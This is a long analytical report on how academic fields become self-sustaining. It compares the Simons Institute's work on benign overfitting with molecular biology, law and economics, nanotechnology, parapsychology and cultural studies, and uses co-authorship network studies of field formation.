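Let n be the number of data points, k the number of important directions, and λᵢ the variance in each of the remaining directions. The effective number of minor directions is:

R = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If all the minor directions vary equally, R is the number of them. Leaving out constants, errors in the data add k/n + n/R to the prediction error. With 100 data points, 5 important directions and 10,000 equal minor ones, this is 0.05 + 0.01, or 0.06. With only 200 minor directions, it is 0.05 + 0.5, or 0.55. The model therefore needs far more minor directions than data points. Their total variance must also be small enough not to distort the model's estimate of the real pattern.

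Bartlett had some interest in crediting the institute. He became its associate director in July 2017, soon after the programme, according to Berkeley News' *Shafi Goldwasser Appointed Director of the Simons Institute*. But Mikhail Belkin, who co-wrote four of the five earlier papers, also acknowledges its influence. In *Fit without fear* (2021), a survey of the subject, Belkin thanks the institute for many of the discussions that shaped the survey, which took place at the 2017 programme and another in summer 2019.

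The programme probably sped up this research without being essential to it. Zhang's experiment was already public and would have puzzled theorists wherever they met. Two other teams, one including Belkin, reached related results at about the same time as Bartlett's team, which heard about them only after presenting its own. Acknowledgements can also overstate a programme's influence. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) thanks participants in the summer 2019 programme for discussions that improved its presentation, but its first version had already appeared in March.

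The collaboration continued with money from elsewhere. In 2020 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Simons Foundation gave a team led by Berkeley $10 million over five years to study the theory of deep learning. Seven other institutions took part. Bartlett directed the team and Belkin was a principal investigator, according to the Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning*. A second team, led by Johns Hopkins University, received the same amount.

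*Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023), a paper from the Berkeley-led collaboration, extends the question to a simple kind of neural network. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) includes work that two of its authors did while visiting a different Berkeley institute, one for mathematicians. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) still cites the result of Bartlett and colleagues. Research on the topic no longer depends on the Simons Institute, but the people who do it still work in departments of statistics, mathematics and computer science.

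### Language models and AI safety

In October 2023 the Simons Institute (2023) invited applications for a special year on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to run from autumn 2024 to spring 2025. As part of that year, the institute and IVADO, an AI research consortium in Montreal, held a five-day workshop on safety in April 2025. According to IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs*, the organisers wanted to know how theory could help keep even a superintelligent system safe and aligned with humans.

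The agenda listed no university affiliation for seven of the 23 speakers. They came from the AI company Anthropic, two British government bodies and four small organisations that work on AI safety or alignment. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute asked whether "scalable oversight", a family of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check, could ever provide guarantees. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who became the institute's director in 2018, spoke about what AI safety can learn from cryptography, where researchers have long experience of proving what an untrusted party cannot do.

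In June 2026 theorists held a three-day workshop, *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI*, at STOC, one of their field's main annual conferences. It has so far produced less than the 2017 programme. Its organisers complained that generative AI had developed largely without their community's ideas. They might have organised the workshop anyway, since by then AI was hard for any computer scientist to ignore. Still, unlike the first bioethicists, theorists who became interested in AI safety already had a conference where they could discuss it.

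### Renewal and evaluation

In 2020 the Simons Foundation renewed its support with $35.5 million for the period from 2022 to June 2032, or about $3.6 million a year. That is roughly 40% less per year than in the first decade, before adjusting for inflation. In 2023 Simons Foundation International gave $40 million and promised to match another $25 million (The Daily Californian, *A game changer*, 2023). The Simons Foundation (2025) describes this donor as an independent foundation in Bermuda that shares its mission. Although the institute has a university host, its largest gifts have come from two closely linked donors.

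The available assessments are favourable, but most come from people with a stake in the institute. More than a thousand visiting scientists took part in its first five years, and the theorists' own professional group called it "a game-changer for theory". The blogger from the losing Chicago team, who had less reason to praise it, also thought Berkeley had done well. None of these assessments compares researchers who attended with similar researchers who did not. The Simons Foundation says that its support for mathematics and theoretical computer science led to more efficient LED bulbs and advances in quantum cryptography, but it doesn't separate the institute's contribution from that of its other grants.

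### Founding a field and serving one

The institute could perhaps be credited with founding the study of perfect fits. Within about three years, an odd experimental result became a research topic with a name, a literature and a large grant. Statisticians and computer scientists worked on it together, and some of them might not have met otherwise.

The researchers involved already had jobs, journals to publish in and students to whom they could teach the new results. Theoretical computer science would have passed at least four of this report's five tests in 2011, and probably all of them, so passing them now is not evidence of the institute's influence. A better measure is how what theorists have studied since 2012 differs from what they would have studied without the institute. Judging by its machine-learning programmes, the institute strengthened the field and led some theorists to work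 on new questions.

A semester on language models also takes a theorist away from other subjects. The institute partly makes up for this by returning to older ones. In summer 2025 it held a programme titled "Cryptography 10 Years Later", for which Kannan (2024) had invited fellows the year before.

Some of the institute's work serves people already in the field. The blog post *Women In Theory* announced a 2022 workshop, run by Goldwasser, to help women studying theory in different departments get to know each other. More recently, theorists have used the institute to discuss the future of their research now that AI can do some of it. *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, by the blogger siddevic, describes one such discussion, led by Hsin-Yuan Huang.

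In 2012, a reader of the advisory board member's post asked whether the institute would have any permanent positions. It has almost none of its own. Berkeley recruited Goldwasser from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the theorist Luca Trevisan from Stanford to help lead it, but they became professors in Berkeley's departments. The institute also can't give a young researcher five years to work on a risky problem. Even a semester is too long for some people. The blogger who wrote the Computational Complexity post never spent one there because of a job as a department head, and the institute's fundraisers hoped that the 2023 gift would help researchers with small children or elderly parents.

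The institute's lack of permanent jobs does little harm to a young theorist, because many universities advertise posts in the subject and some of the people judging her applications may have worked alongside her in Berkeley. It matters more to a biologist who spends a semester learning about algorithms, since other biologists will decide whether the time was well spent. Visitors to a groundwater institute on the Simons model would have the same difficulty, because no department hires in their subject.

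## Comparing fields that grew, stalled or needed no institute

The Santa Fe Institute, the two bioethics institutes and the Simons Institute are all still open and well known. Anyone who draws lessons only from such survivors may mistake their shared traits for the causes of their success.

Five other cases offer a partial correction. Molecular biology grew without a founding institute. Law and economics spread from a centre that moved between three universities. Molecular nanotechnology stalled despite having an institute and a famous advocate, as did parapsychology, which had its own laboratory, journal and society. Cultural studies carried on after the University of Birmingham closed the centre where it began.

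### Selection on the outcome

Researchers select on the outcome when they choose cases because of how they turned out. Suppose that 100 groups try to found a field and 20 succeed. Of those 20, 18 had a determined founder and a rich donor, but so did 72 of the 80 that failed. The success rate was therefore 20% both for groups with these advantages (18 of 90) and for groups without them (2 of 10), so the founder and the donor made no difference. A historian who studied only the 20 successes would have no way to see this and might conclude that the founder and the donor were the reason they succeeded.

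The remedy is to include failures, preferably ones that started out looking like the successes. These are hard to find because most failed attempts leave few records. The ones people remember are unusual, often because their leaders made very large claims. Comparing famous successes with famous failures may therefore make large claims look more harmful than they are, because it leaves out failed attempts whose leaders claimed less.

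### How Muehlhauser chose his cases

Muehlhauser compared bioethics with seven other fields and movements for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He drew the list from the organisation's earlier research on the history of philanthropy, an almanac of American giving, colleagues' suggestions and his own knowledge. He favoured cases that had helpful sources and resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it stood in mid-2016. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the rest more quickly, spending less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, for example.

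Muehlhauser chose cases with good sources, which favours famous fields, although he did include two that had barely grown. His employer, Coefficient Giving, also had an interest in the answer because it funds AI safety, where he expected to apply the lessons first. Grantmakers may be too ready to believe that grants work, but they also have good reason to find out when grants fail.

Muehlhauser's main finding is that funders have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and centres, and that these often work. He did not choose his cases at random, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. He also found that fields differ greatly in how much of their growth came from deliberate effort.

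Geriatrics, the medicine of old age, already had journals, textbooks and societies in the United States when the John A. Hartford Foundation adopted it in the early 1980s. By 2012 the foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million. It also worked with its grantees to get questions about older patients into licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject. American environmentalism, by contrast, grew mainly through many small donors and some luck. A 1969 law included vague wording about environmental impact statements, and the major environmental groups paid it little attention until they realised they could use it to sue federal agencies.

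### Molecular biology without a founding institute

In 1932 Warren Weaver, a mathematician, took charge of the natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation. He thought biologists would make faster progress with the instruments and methods of physics and chemistry. *Warren Weaver* (Rees, 1987), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, puts his division's budget at roughly $2 million a year, a large share of all the money then available for research in the United States.

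Weaver spent the Rockefeller Foundation's money on scientists who already had laboratories. *The Management of Science* (Kohler, 1976) describes Weaver's favourite method, a "project-grant" of about $6,700 a year, usually for three years. Each grant paid for a specific plan, which often required a physicist or chemist to work with a biologist. In Copenhagen, for example, the physicist Niels Bohr, the chemist George de Hevesy and the physiologist August Krogh received money to use radioactive isotopes in physiology. The universities paid the overheads. Weaver had selected 39 projects by the end of 1934, and in its 1938 annual report the foundation called the subject "molecular biology", a term he had coined.

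Simon Flexner, the director of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, objected that the plan would tempt scientists into subjects for the sake of grants. He also questioned whether a mathematician was competent to direct biology. Weaver conceded in 1936 that a good part of the money had increased the amount of research without changing its character. He thought the programme had succeeded mainly through a smaller number of projects that would not have happened otherwise.

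The grants worked best in subjects that already had departments. Biochemistry and genetics had posts, students and agreed problems, so Weaver could change what their researchers did without creating jobs for them. Biophysics had hardly any of these. Weaver called it "an orphan subject" because young physicists who took it up had little chance of a permanent post. To establish it, the foundation would have had to endow professorships and build laboratories, which it was unwilling to do in 1938. This contrast within one programme supports Ben-David and Collins's emphasis on jobs, although Weaver's decision not to invest in biophysics also helped to keep it small.

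Kohler credits the programme with changes of direction, especially in biochemistry. The older leaders of American biochemistry received little of the money. By the late 1930s a new generation of biochemists knew how to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge, a machine that separates large molecules by spinning them very fast. The historian Pnina Abir-Am has disputed the foundation's importance since 1982. She argues that it sped up the use of molecular methods in the life sciences but did not directly help establish molecular biology's identity as a discipline.

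Admirers usually cite the Nobel Prizes, which is again selection on the outcome. Rees reports that the geneticist George Beadle identified 18 laureates from 1954 to 1965 whose work involved molecular biology, and that 15 of them had received Rockefeller money, on average more than 19 years before the prize. Nobody can tell whether 15 out of 18 is high without knowing how many equally able biologists had the foundation's support and won nothing. The long interval shows that Weaver and his staff recognised talent early, but it doesn't show that the laureates would have failed without them.

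Max Delbrück's testimony is better evidence because it concerns what would have happened without the foundation's money. Delbrück, a physicist who became a biologist, wrote to Weaver in 1967 that he could hardly have made his contributions without its support from 1937 to the mid-1940s. He may have overstated how much the support mattered because he was writing to a former benefactor, but he had no post in biology and did need someone to pay for his move into the field.

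Molecular biology grew after the Rockefeller Foundation stopped funding it, which is the strongest sign that the field no longer needed the foundation's support. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation's programme in experimental biology ran from 1933 to 1951, and by the 1950s governments and companies were funding the research on a larger scale. Weaver planned the foundation's exit himself and moved its money into agriculture.

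*Turning Risk Appetite Into Impact* (2026), an admiring essay, estimates that Weaver put about 80% of his division's budget into the young field of molecular biology for two decades. It urges the OpenAI Foundation, which has a large sum to give away, to find and back people like him. Concentrating the money clearly worked for molecular biology. But a donor who had put 80% of a budget into a field that failed in 1932 would not be the subject of an admiring essay today, so Weaver's success is weak evidence about how risky the strategy is.

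### Law and economics

Scholars of law and economics use economic reasoning to study legal rules, asking, for instance, whether a rule about accidents leads people to take sensible precautions. *Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines* (Gindis and Medema, 2026) describes this as a niche subject at Chicago and Yale in the 1950s and 1960s. By the late 1980s it was an established part of American legal education.

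Henry Manne, a law professor, did much to spread law and economics by teaching economics to people who already had influential jobs. At the University of Rochester he ran summer seminars for law professors. According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2014), which draws on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles, Manne turned down an offer from Yale in 1973. He went instead to the University of Miami, where he had a free hand to start a Law and Economics Center. The centre later moved to Emory University and then to George Mason University, where Manne became dean of the law school.

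A professor who attended one of Manne's seminars returned to a secure post and could start teaching the material at once, without having to find an employer for an unfamiliar combination of skills, as Santa Fe's postdoctoral researchers did. Manne also raised money for economists to take law degrees, and 16 of the 33 participants found academic jobs, mostly in law schools. Gindis and Medema (2022) describe the Miami centre as the model for similar centres at many leading law schools over the next two decades.

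Manne also taught federal judges, 40% of whom had attended one of his seminars by 1990, according to Muehlhauser's summary of Teles. The attendees included 67 appeals judges, as well as Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas, who both reached the Supreme Court. The seminars gave the field users outside the research community, some of whom could turn its ideas into law.

The John M. Olin Foundation learned about law and economics from Manne and in the early 1980s began paying for programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other schools felt they had to keep up. Between 1986 and 1989 Olin funded eight more, including Stanford, Columbia and Toronto. Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million from 1985 to 1989, a small sum for a lasting place in so many law schools.

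There is much better evidence than interviews and memoirs about Manne's course for judges, which almost half of federal judges took between 1976 and 1999. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) compares each judge's decisions before and after the course, using published appeals court opinions and a million criminal sentences. Judges of all backgrounds wanted to attend, and Manne's staff admitted them in order of application, so those who took the course early were probably much like those who took it later.

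Ash and colleagues found that judges used more economic language and gave more conservative rulings in economic cases after attending the course. They ruled against regulators more often and imposed more and longer prison sentences. The study shows that a short course can change how powerful people act for years afterwards, but not that this one made law and economics grow as an academic subject. That growth depended more on the law schools.

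The law schools might have turned to economics without Manne. Gindis and Medema argue that his enterprise would have failed without two conditions he did not create: many law schools already wanted to bring social science into their teaching, and the rival "law and society" movement, which applied sociology to law, had not become established there. Law and economics also offered easy discoveries. Douglas Baird, a later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled that scholars could overturn accepted views in a branch of law after studying it for a few weeks.

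The donors' interests helped as well. Muehlhauser warns that free-market ideas benefit rich people and large companies, who can afford to promote them, so supporters of less profitable ideas may not be able to copy the strategy. But wealthy backing was not enough by itself. In the same period, conservative donors paid for a first set of public-interest law firms, which were organised by region and depended on local businesses. These firms won few important cases, partly because the businesses dropped their free-market principles whenever state intervention suited them. A later set of firms, organised around issues, did much better in the Supreme Court, although the donors and their politics were much the same.

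Law and economics has also moved away from what its patrons wanted. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, moderate liberals increasingly dominate the field and it has become more mathematical, neither of which would have pleased the people who ran the Olin Foundation. Losing control of a field may disappoint its donors, but it is good evidence that researchers can disagree with them and still get hired.

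### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of making things with tiny machines, called assemblers, that would join atoms or molecules precisely. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). That year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California to help people prepare for the technology. The institute held conferences and awarded prizes, but the research its founders hoped for never attracted much money or scientific attention.

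Muehlhauser sees the same pattern here as in cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Supporters wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of the neighbouring sciences. The publicity annoyed chemists, who thought an idea with little evidence was getting more attention than their own research. Some also wrongly suspected that it was getting a lot of money. The chemists then kept their distance, although Drexler needed recruits from chemistry most. In Frickel and Gross's terms, his framing appealed to general readers but not to the researchers he had to persuade.

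The US government eventually spent heavily on nanotechnology. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and in 2003 George W. Bush signed a law that gave it a firmer legal basis. But the money went mainly to chemistry and materials science, and Drexler was largely absent from the programme he had helped to inspire. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley had argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms and would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers.

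A simpler explanation is that assemblers may be impossible, or at least far beyond present methods. Muehlhauser grants that this might fully explain the field's slow growth. The two explanations are hard to separate because people who can't yet build a device can offer little except books and talks about it. Bad relations with chemists could have kept away people who might have tested the idea, but chemists with no stake in the quarrel could also have taken it up later under another name. Comparing the field with other new technologies helps a little in separating the two explanations.

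### Ten technology fields

Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied how academic fields that aim to develop a technology become self-sustaining, and reported their findings on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do the most good with their resources. They counted a field as self-sustaining if it could attract money and experts without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. This is close to saying that the field can continue without its founding institute.

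They chose ten fields:

- artificial intelligence (up to 1974)
- fusion power
- quantum computing
- RNA vaccines
- solid-state batteries
- laboratory-grown meat
- genetic circuits
- DNA nanotechnology
- atomically precise manufacturing, which is Drexler's proposal under another name
- "engineered negligible senescence", a plan to repair the bodily damage that ageing causes

For each year, in most cases from 1920 to 2020, they recorded which of 29 factors were present, such as a prestigious advocate, early prototypes and funding that tolerates failure. They also judged when, if ever, the field had become self-sustaining.

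Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining. The median time from the first deliberate work was 18 years, but genetic circuits took 5 and laboratory-grown meat took 63. The other two fields were still not self-sustaining after 31 and 40 years. Fields with fewer than 13 of the factors were unlikely to become self-sustaining in the following year, while those with more than 20 had a fairly good chance.

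Only two factors were present in all eight successes and absent from both failures: a prototype, meaning any physical device that performed part of the final technology's function, and freedom from opposition by mainstream scientists. All eight successes had at least $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) in funding that tolerated failure before they became self-sustaining, but both failures had also had such funding for a decade or more. Most of the successful fields lacked a prestigious advocate at the time, which fits poorly with Frickel and Gross's view that high-status dissidents play a leading part.

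Snodin acknowledges several weaknesses. The two researchers usually spent only 10 to 20 hours on each field. The same person recorded the factors and chose the year of success, and may have favored a year in which several factors appeared together. Some factors, such as having researchers available, are true of any self-sustaining field almost by definition. The researchers thought of the two failures because they had heard about them from people in their own circles, who may be especially drawn to ambitious ideas that mainstream scientists reject. With only two failures, this bias could explain the whole result about opposition.

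The individual histories help more with the puzzle about Drexler. In *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, Snodin and Kinniment describe how the chemist Ned Seeman spent about twenty years learning to build structures from DNA, until better tools made the results exciting enough to attract other groups. They date the field's success to 2001, partly because of the same federal initiative that left out assemblers. Laboratory-grown meat benefited from publicity. In 2013 its supporters served a prototype burger at a televised tasting, and private investment grew substantially in the following years.

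Publicity is therefore not always harmful, and it may even help a field that has something to show. Drexler's supporters had no working demonstration, so the difficulty of the technology explains why the field stalled better than bad manners do. The quarrel with chemists probably made matters worse, because the field lost some of the people most capable of building a demonstration.

Snodin and Kinniment wrote short histories of eight technology fields, and in none of them do they give the main credit to a founding institute. For artificial intelligence they point to wartime computing and a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and for quantum computing to Peter Shor's discovery in 1994 that a quantum computer could break widely used codes, after which the US government took a strong interest. The eight fields seem to have developed without an institute as their main cause, though the histories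 are brief and speculative and may leave out a part that an institute played.

### Parapsychology at Duke University

J. B. Rhine, a botanist by training, came to Duke University in North Carolina in 1927 and worked with the psychologist William McDougall. He wanted to test through experiments whether people could perceive things without using their senses. In a typical test, a volunteer tried to name the hidden symbols on a pack of 25 cards, five for each of five symbols. Random guessing would get five right on average.

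In *Extra-Sensory Perception* (1934), Rhine reported 85,724 guesses, of which 24,364 were correct, or about 7.1 in every 25. Chance alone would give about 17,145. If the guesses were independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how far luck normally moves such a total, would be:

√(85,724 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 117

The excess of about 7,200 correct guesses is more than 60 times this figure. Luck can't explain it, so either some of the volunteers had an unknown ability or something was wrong with the experiments.

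Rhine was a capable organiser. He had a laboratory at Duke, started the *Journal of Parapsychology* in 1937 and proposed the Parapsychological Association, which researchers formed in 1957. The American Association for the Advancement of Science accepted the association as an affiliate in 1969. To an outsider in 1970, parapsychology might have looked like a small but established science. Drexler's supporters never had as much institutional support.

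Most scientists did not accept parapsychology's central claim, that some people have extrasensory perception. Critics pointed out that volunteers in J. B. Rhine's experiments at Duke could sometimes see the symbols through the backs of the cards, or pick up cues from the person holding them. Scores tended to fall when experimenters tightened the conditions. At Princeton, W. S. Cox recorded 25,064 guesses from 132 people and found no sign of the ability. Rhine retired in 1965 and continued his work at a private foundation, because Duke did not keep his laboratory going without him. In 1974 colleagues caught the director of his new institute, Walter Levy, faking results.

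Parapsychologists have sometimes blamed prejudice, and many psychologists were hostile. But the explanation that the claim was wrong is much stronger here than for nanotechnology, because any psychology department could test the claim with a pack of cards, while nobody has been able to test an assembler. A large effect that appeared reliably under strict conditions would have won converts, as other strange findings have. Rhine also failed even though he had done his main experiments before he became famous, and so avoided the mistake that Muehlhauser attributes to Drexler.

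A body of research can pass some of the five tests even if its main claim is false. Parapsychologists trained students at the University of Edinburgh, ran journals and argued about one another's methods. The test of outside use comes closest to checking whether the claim is true, because users can stop paying for a method that doesn't work. American intelligence agencies paid for research on "remote viewing", the supposed ability to see distant places, for about two decades. They stopped in 1995, after an outside review concluded that remote viewing had never produced useful intelligence.

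Zollman's case for persisting with an unpopular method holds only if the method is better, but an institute protects the method whether or not it is. Rhine's laboratory gave an unpopular idea a long and fair trial, which was worth doing, but it also kept people working on the idea for decades after the results had gone against it.

### Cultural studies after Birmingham

Richard Hoggart, a professor of English, founded the Centre for Contemporary Cultural Studies at the University of Birmingham in 1964, with money from Allen Lane of Penguin Books. Hoggart thought popular magazines, television and the everyday life of working people deserved the close attention that English departments gave to novels. The sociologist Stuart Hall, who led the centre for most of the 1970s, brought in ideas from Marxism and European social theory.

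The centre had only a handful of staff, and most of its members were postgraduates. These students worked in groups and published their own papers, so they had a public reputation before they finished their degrees. One group produced *Resistance Through Rituals*, on youth subcultures such as mods and skinheads, and another wrote *Policing the Crisis* (1978), about the public panic over mugging. Because the centre belonged to a university, it could award students degrees that employers recognised.

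Jobs were available because polytechnics and new universities in Britain were starting courses in media and communication and needed teachers. Hall left for the Open University in 1979. Other former members took the subject to the United States and elsewhere, where departments of English, communication and sociology adopted it. In effect, they followed the pattern Ben-David and Collins described, bringing a new combination of methods to subjects that had vacancies.

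Members of the centre disagreed with its leaders early and in public. *Women Take Issue* (1978), written by a group of women at the centre, criticised its neglect of feminism. *The Empire Strikes Back* (1982) made a similar complaint about race. The historian E. P. Thompson, whose work had helped to inspire the subject, attacked its emphasis on abstract theory. The critics still had careers in cultural studies, and several became better known than the people they had criticised.

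Any institute with a host risks being closed by it. In 2002 the university closed the department that had grown out of the centre, after a disappointing result in the national research assessment the year before. Students and academics around the world protested without success.

By then cultural studies no longer depended on Birmingham. Other universities had their own degrees, several journals had editors with no ties to Birmingham, and in the year of the closure scholars formed an international Association for Cultural Studies. Few fields have been tested so directly on whether they could continue without the place that founded them. The closure does not show how much Birmingham contributed, since Raymond Williams and others were writing about culture independently, and media courses would have needed teachers anyway.

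### Results on the five tests

The three fields that spread did so through institutions that were already hiring. Weaver paid scientists who had university posts, Manne taught professors and judges, and Birmingham's students found work on new courses. Drexler and Rhine had their own organisations, but few others hired people in their fields. Employers may have stayed away because the claims were doubtful, so better job placement might not have saved either field.

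| Case | Training elsewhere | Jobs elsewhere | Independent journals and societies | Outside users | Open disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Pass: universities worldwide teach it | Pass: universities, hospitals and companies hire for it | Pass: its own journal from 1959, and many since | Strong pass: medicine, industry and agriculture | Pass: no founder or funder controls careers |
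| Law and economics | Pass: many leading law schools have programmes | Pass: law schools hire for it | Pass: the American Law and Economics Association first met in 1991 | Strong pass: federal judges | Pass: many of its scholars reject the early donors' politics |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Mostly a fail | Fail: employers hire chemists and materials scientists | Mostly a fail: the Foresight Institute ran the main meetings | Fail: no working technology to use | Doubtful: the main critics were outsiders |
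| Parapsychology | Partial pass: a few universities, notably Edinburgh | Mostly a fail | Pass | Fail: intelligence agencies stopped paying in 1995 | Partial pass: open on methods, less so on whether the effect exists |
| Cultural studies | Pass: degrees in many countries | Pass: though often in other departments | Pass | Weak: mainly teachers of media and culture | Strong pass: members criticised the founders from the 1970s |

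## What publication records show

Case histories mostly cover people and events that somebody thought worth recording. Publication databases include thousands of researchers whom no historian has interviewed, even those who wrote two papers on a subject before moving on to other subjects. Each record lists a paper's authors and the works they cited, so an analyst can see who worked with whom and whose results they used. The analyst can then check whether research on a subject extends beyond the institute that started it.

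### How a field appears in a co-authorship network

A co-authorship network links two researchers if they have written a paper together. Suppose a team studying wet cellars in Liverpool and a team studying flooded tunnels in Milan start as separate clusters. The clusters merge when a member of one team writes a paper with a member of the other. After enough such papers, most authors belong to a single cluster, called the giant component, in which a chain of shared papers connects any two of them.

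Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, looked for this change in nine subjects, from string theory to bird flu. Luís Bettencourt, who had also studied how cities grow, worked at the Santa Fe Institute, and David Kaiser at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They measured a subject's age by its number of authors instead of by years, because the number of links then followed a simple formula:

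E = Eᵢ × Nᵅ

N is the number of authors so far, E is the number of links between them, and Eᵢ and α are constants that differ from field to field. Each link belongs to two people, so the average author has 2E/N links, or:

2E/N = 2Eᵢ × Nᵅ⁻¹

For sustainability science, Eᵢ is 0.15 and α is 1.27. With 6,285 authors, the average author has 2 × 0.15 × 6,285^0.27, or about 3.2, links. If the number of authors doubles, the number of links becomes 2.4 times as large, so the average rises to about 3.8.

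| Authors in sustainability science | Links between them | Average links per author |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 970 | 1.9 |
| 6,285 | 10,000 | 3.2 |
| 12,570 | 24,100 | 3.8 |
| 36,984 (the total by 2009) | 94,900 | 5.1 |

If α is 1, the average stays the same however many people join. Bettencourt and Kaiser had found this in earlier data on cold fusion, a claimed way to produce nuclear energy at room temperature that most physicists rejected. Newcomers to cold fusion wrote papers in small groups that did not merge. In nearly every other field Bettencourt and Kaiser had studied, α was between 1.05 and 1.38.

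Once the average number of links passes a critical level, a giant component appears. Bettencourt and Kaiser take this as a sign that a topic has become a field, since people can collaborate widely only if they share questions, concepts and methods. The number of authors when this happened varied greatly from field to field.

| Field | Authors by the end of the data | Authors when the giant component appeared | Average links per author at that point |
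|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu (H5N1) | 66,629 | 18 | 3.7 |
| Scrapie and prions | 14,620 | 61 | 2.0 |
| String theory | 25,022 | 915 | 2.0 |
| Nanotechnology | 333,990 | 1,460 | 3.7 |
| Sustainability science | 36,984 | 6,285 | 3.1 |

The averages in this table come from counts in the records. The formula gives a value close to the counted average for sustainability science but only 1.9 for nanotechnology, because it tends to underestimate the links in small networks.

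Bettencourt and Kaiser compare the formation of a field to boiling. Water and carbon dioxide boil at different temperatures, but near the boiling point both follow the same mathematical laws. Similarly, one set of exponents fitted all nine fields reasonably well, although the data near the transition were sparse and noisy. The best fit implies that a field at the moment of formation resembles an easily broken chain of tight groups, each joined to the next by a few people. An institute that brings in visitors from several groups could supply some of these connecting people, but Bettencourt and Kaiser did not study what institutes do.

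Their result is more useful for explaining how past fields formed than for deciding which new ones to fund. String theory needed two links per author and bird flu nearly four, so nobody could have used either figure to predict when the other field would form. The nine fields had also all grown large, so this sample was again selected on the outcome, with cold fusion as the only clear contrast. Links per author can also rise just because teams get bigger. A paper with three authors creates at most 3 links, while one with ten creates up to 45, even if all ten work in the same laboratory.

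### How separate groups join up

In *Complete trails of co-authorship network evolution*, Lee, Goh and colleagues (2010) followed research on complex networks, a subject Watts and Newman helped develop while at Santa Fe, to see what connects the groups. Their monthly data covered 5,008 papers by 6,816 authors from June 1998 to December 2008.

The network passed through three stages. Small groups first formed independently. They then joined into one large cluster that branched like a tree, with few connections between the branches. From about 2004, researchers on distant branches began to write papers together, and the cluster became more interconnected, with most people six or seven steps apart.

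Only 2.8% of new co-author links connected separate clusters. In December 2003, a single paper with four authors merged two large clusters. When two established authors wrote together for the first time, they already had a co-author in common 47% of the time, compared with 1.5% if they had paired up at random. If researchers left to themselves mostly work with friends of friends, a workshop that brings strangers together may lead to collaborations that their ordinary work would not.

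Lee and colleagues suggest that meetings helped. The large cluster formed at about the time of the first international conference on the subject, in Kiel in 2001, and kept growing around the time of another in Santa Fe in 2003. The only evidence here is that the dates coincide, and people organise conferences on subjects that are already growing. There is better evidence that COSIN, a European research project, helped, because everyone who wrote the two papers that first connected distant branches, in early 2004, was a member.

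Most of these collaborations did not last. Lee and colleagues removed any link that the two authors had not renewed within two years, a typical length for a postdoctoral contract. Of the links formed up to 2006, 86% had lapsed by the end of 2008. With lapsed links removed, the largest cluster held about a tenth of all authors, compared with almost half when all links were kept. Only 272 of the cluster's 727 members in December 2006 were still in it two years later, though it had grown to 1,195.

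Lee and colleagues read this turnover as a sign of vigour. It is equally consistent with a scientific platform, where people come to learn a method and take it with them when they leave. Collaborations that begin in a crisis may be especially short. Transforming Society reports that interdisciplinary teams of people who had not worked together before produced much of the early research on COVID-19, and that smaller teams within single countries later took over.

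### A test on fifty topics

The early studies covered a handful of subjects, and researchers chose by hand which papers belonged to each. Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, automated this step. They took 189,000 papers on condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, from a public archive. A program sorted the papers into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts, without any information about who wrote them.

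The authors came to form a dense giant component in 22 topics, including quantum computing, and a looser, treelike one in another 17. The remaining 11 had none, by the count in the study's appendix. Some of the 11 were never real subjects. One consisted of review articles that the program had grouped together because they share stock phrases, and three had fewer than a hundred papers each. Random selections of papers did not produce the same pattern either, so a giant component seems to reflect a common subject.

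The result also depends on the database. Citron and Way repeated the analysis on 660,000 papers from the Web of Science, a commercial index. Researchers on the mechanical properties of materials had no giant component in the archive but a dense one in the index, because experimenters use the archive less. Researchers on complex networks had a dense giant component in the archive but none in the index, where the topic had only about a quarter as many papers. Citron and Way conclude that a large majority of topics form a dense giant component, but this is true only if we count topics that form one in either database, which 32 of the 50 do.

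As in the study of complex networks, letting links expire changed the result. When links expired after five years without renewal, quantum computing kept its giant component, but research on electrical and thermal transport lost its loosely connected one. Citron and Way warn that nobody knows which rule best describes how people enter and leave a field.

They also point out that a topic without a giant component may still be well established. All 50 topics belonged to physics, which had departments to employ the people working on them. That included researchers on disordered systems, such as materials full of impurities, who formed no giant component in either database. The test is therefore stronger evidence about how physicists collaborate than about how new fields survive. The test is also not wholly independent of the Santa Fe Institute, since Citron and Way thank people who attended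 its 2015 summer school for helpful discussions.

### Telling a field from a school

A self-contained school can have a giant component too. If a founding institute puts twenty people in one building and they write papers together, all twenty will soon be linked by coauthorship. The bird flu network reached its transition with only 18 authors. The shape of such a network would not show whether the group was starting a field or would remain a self-contained school.

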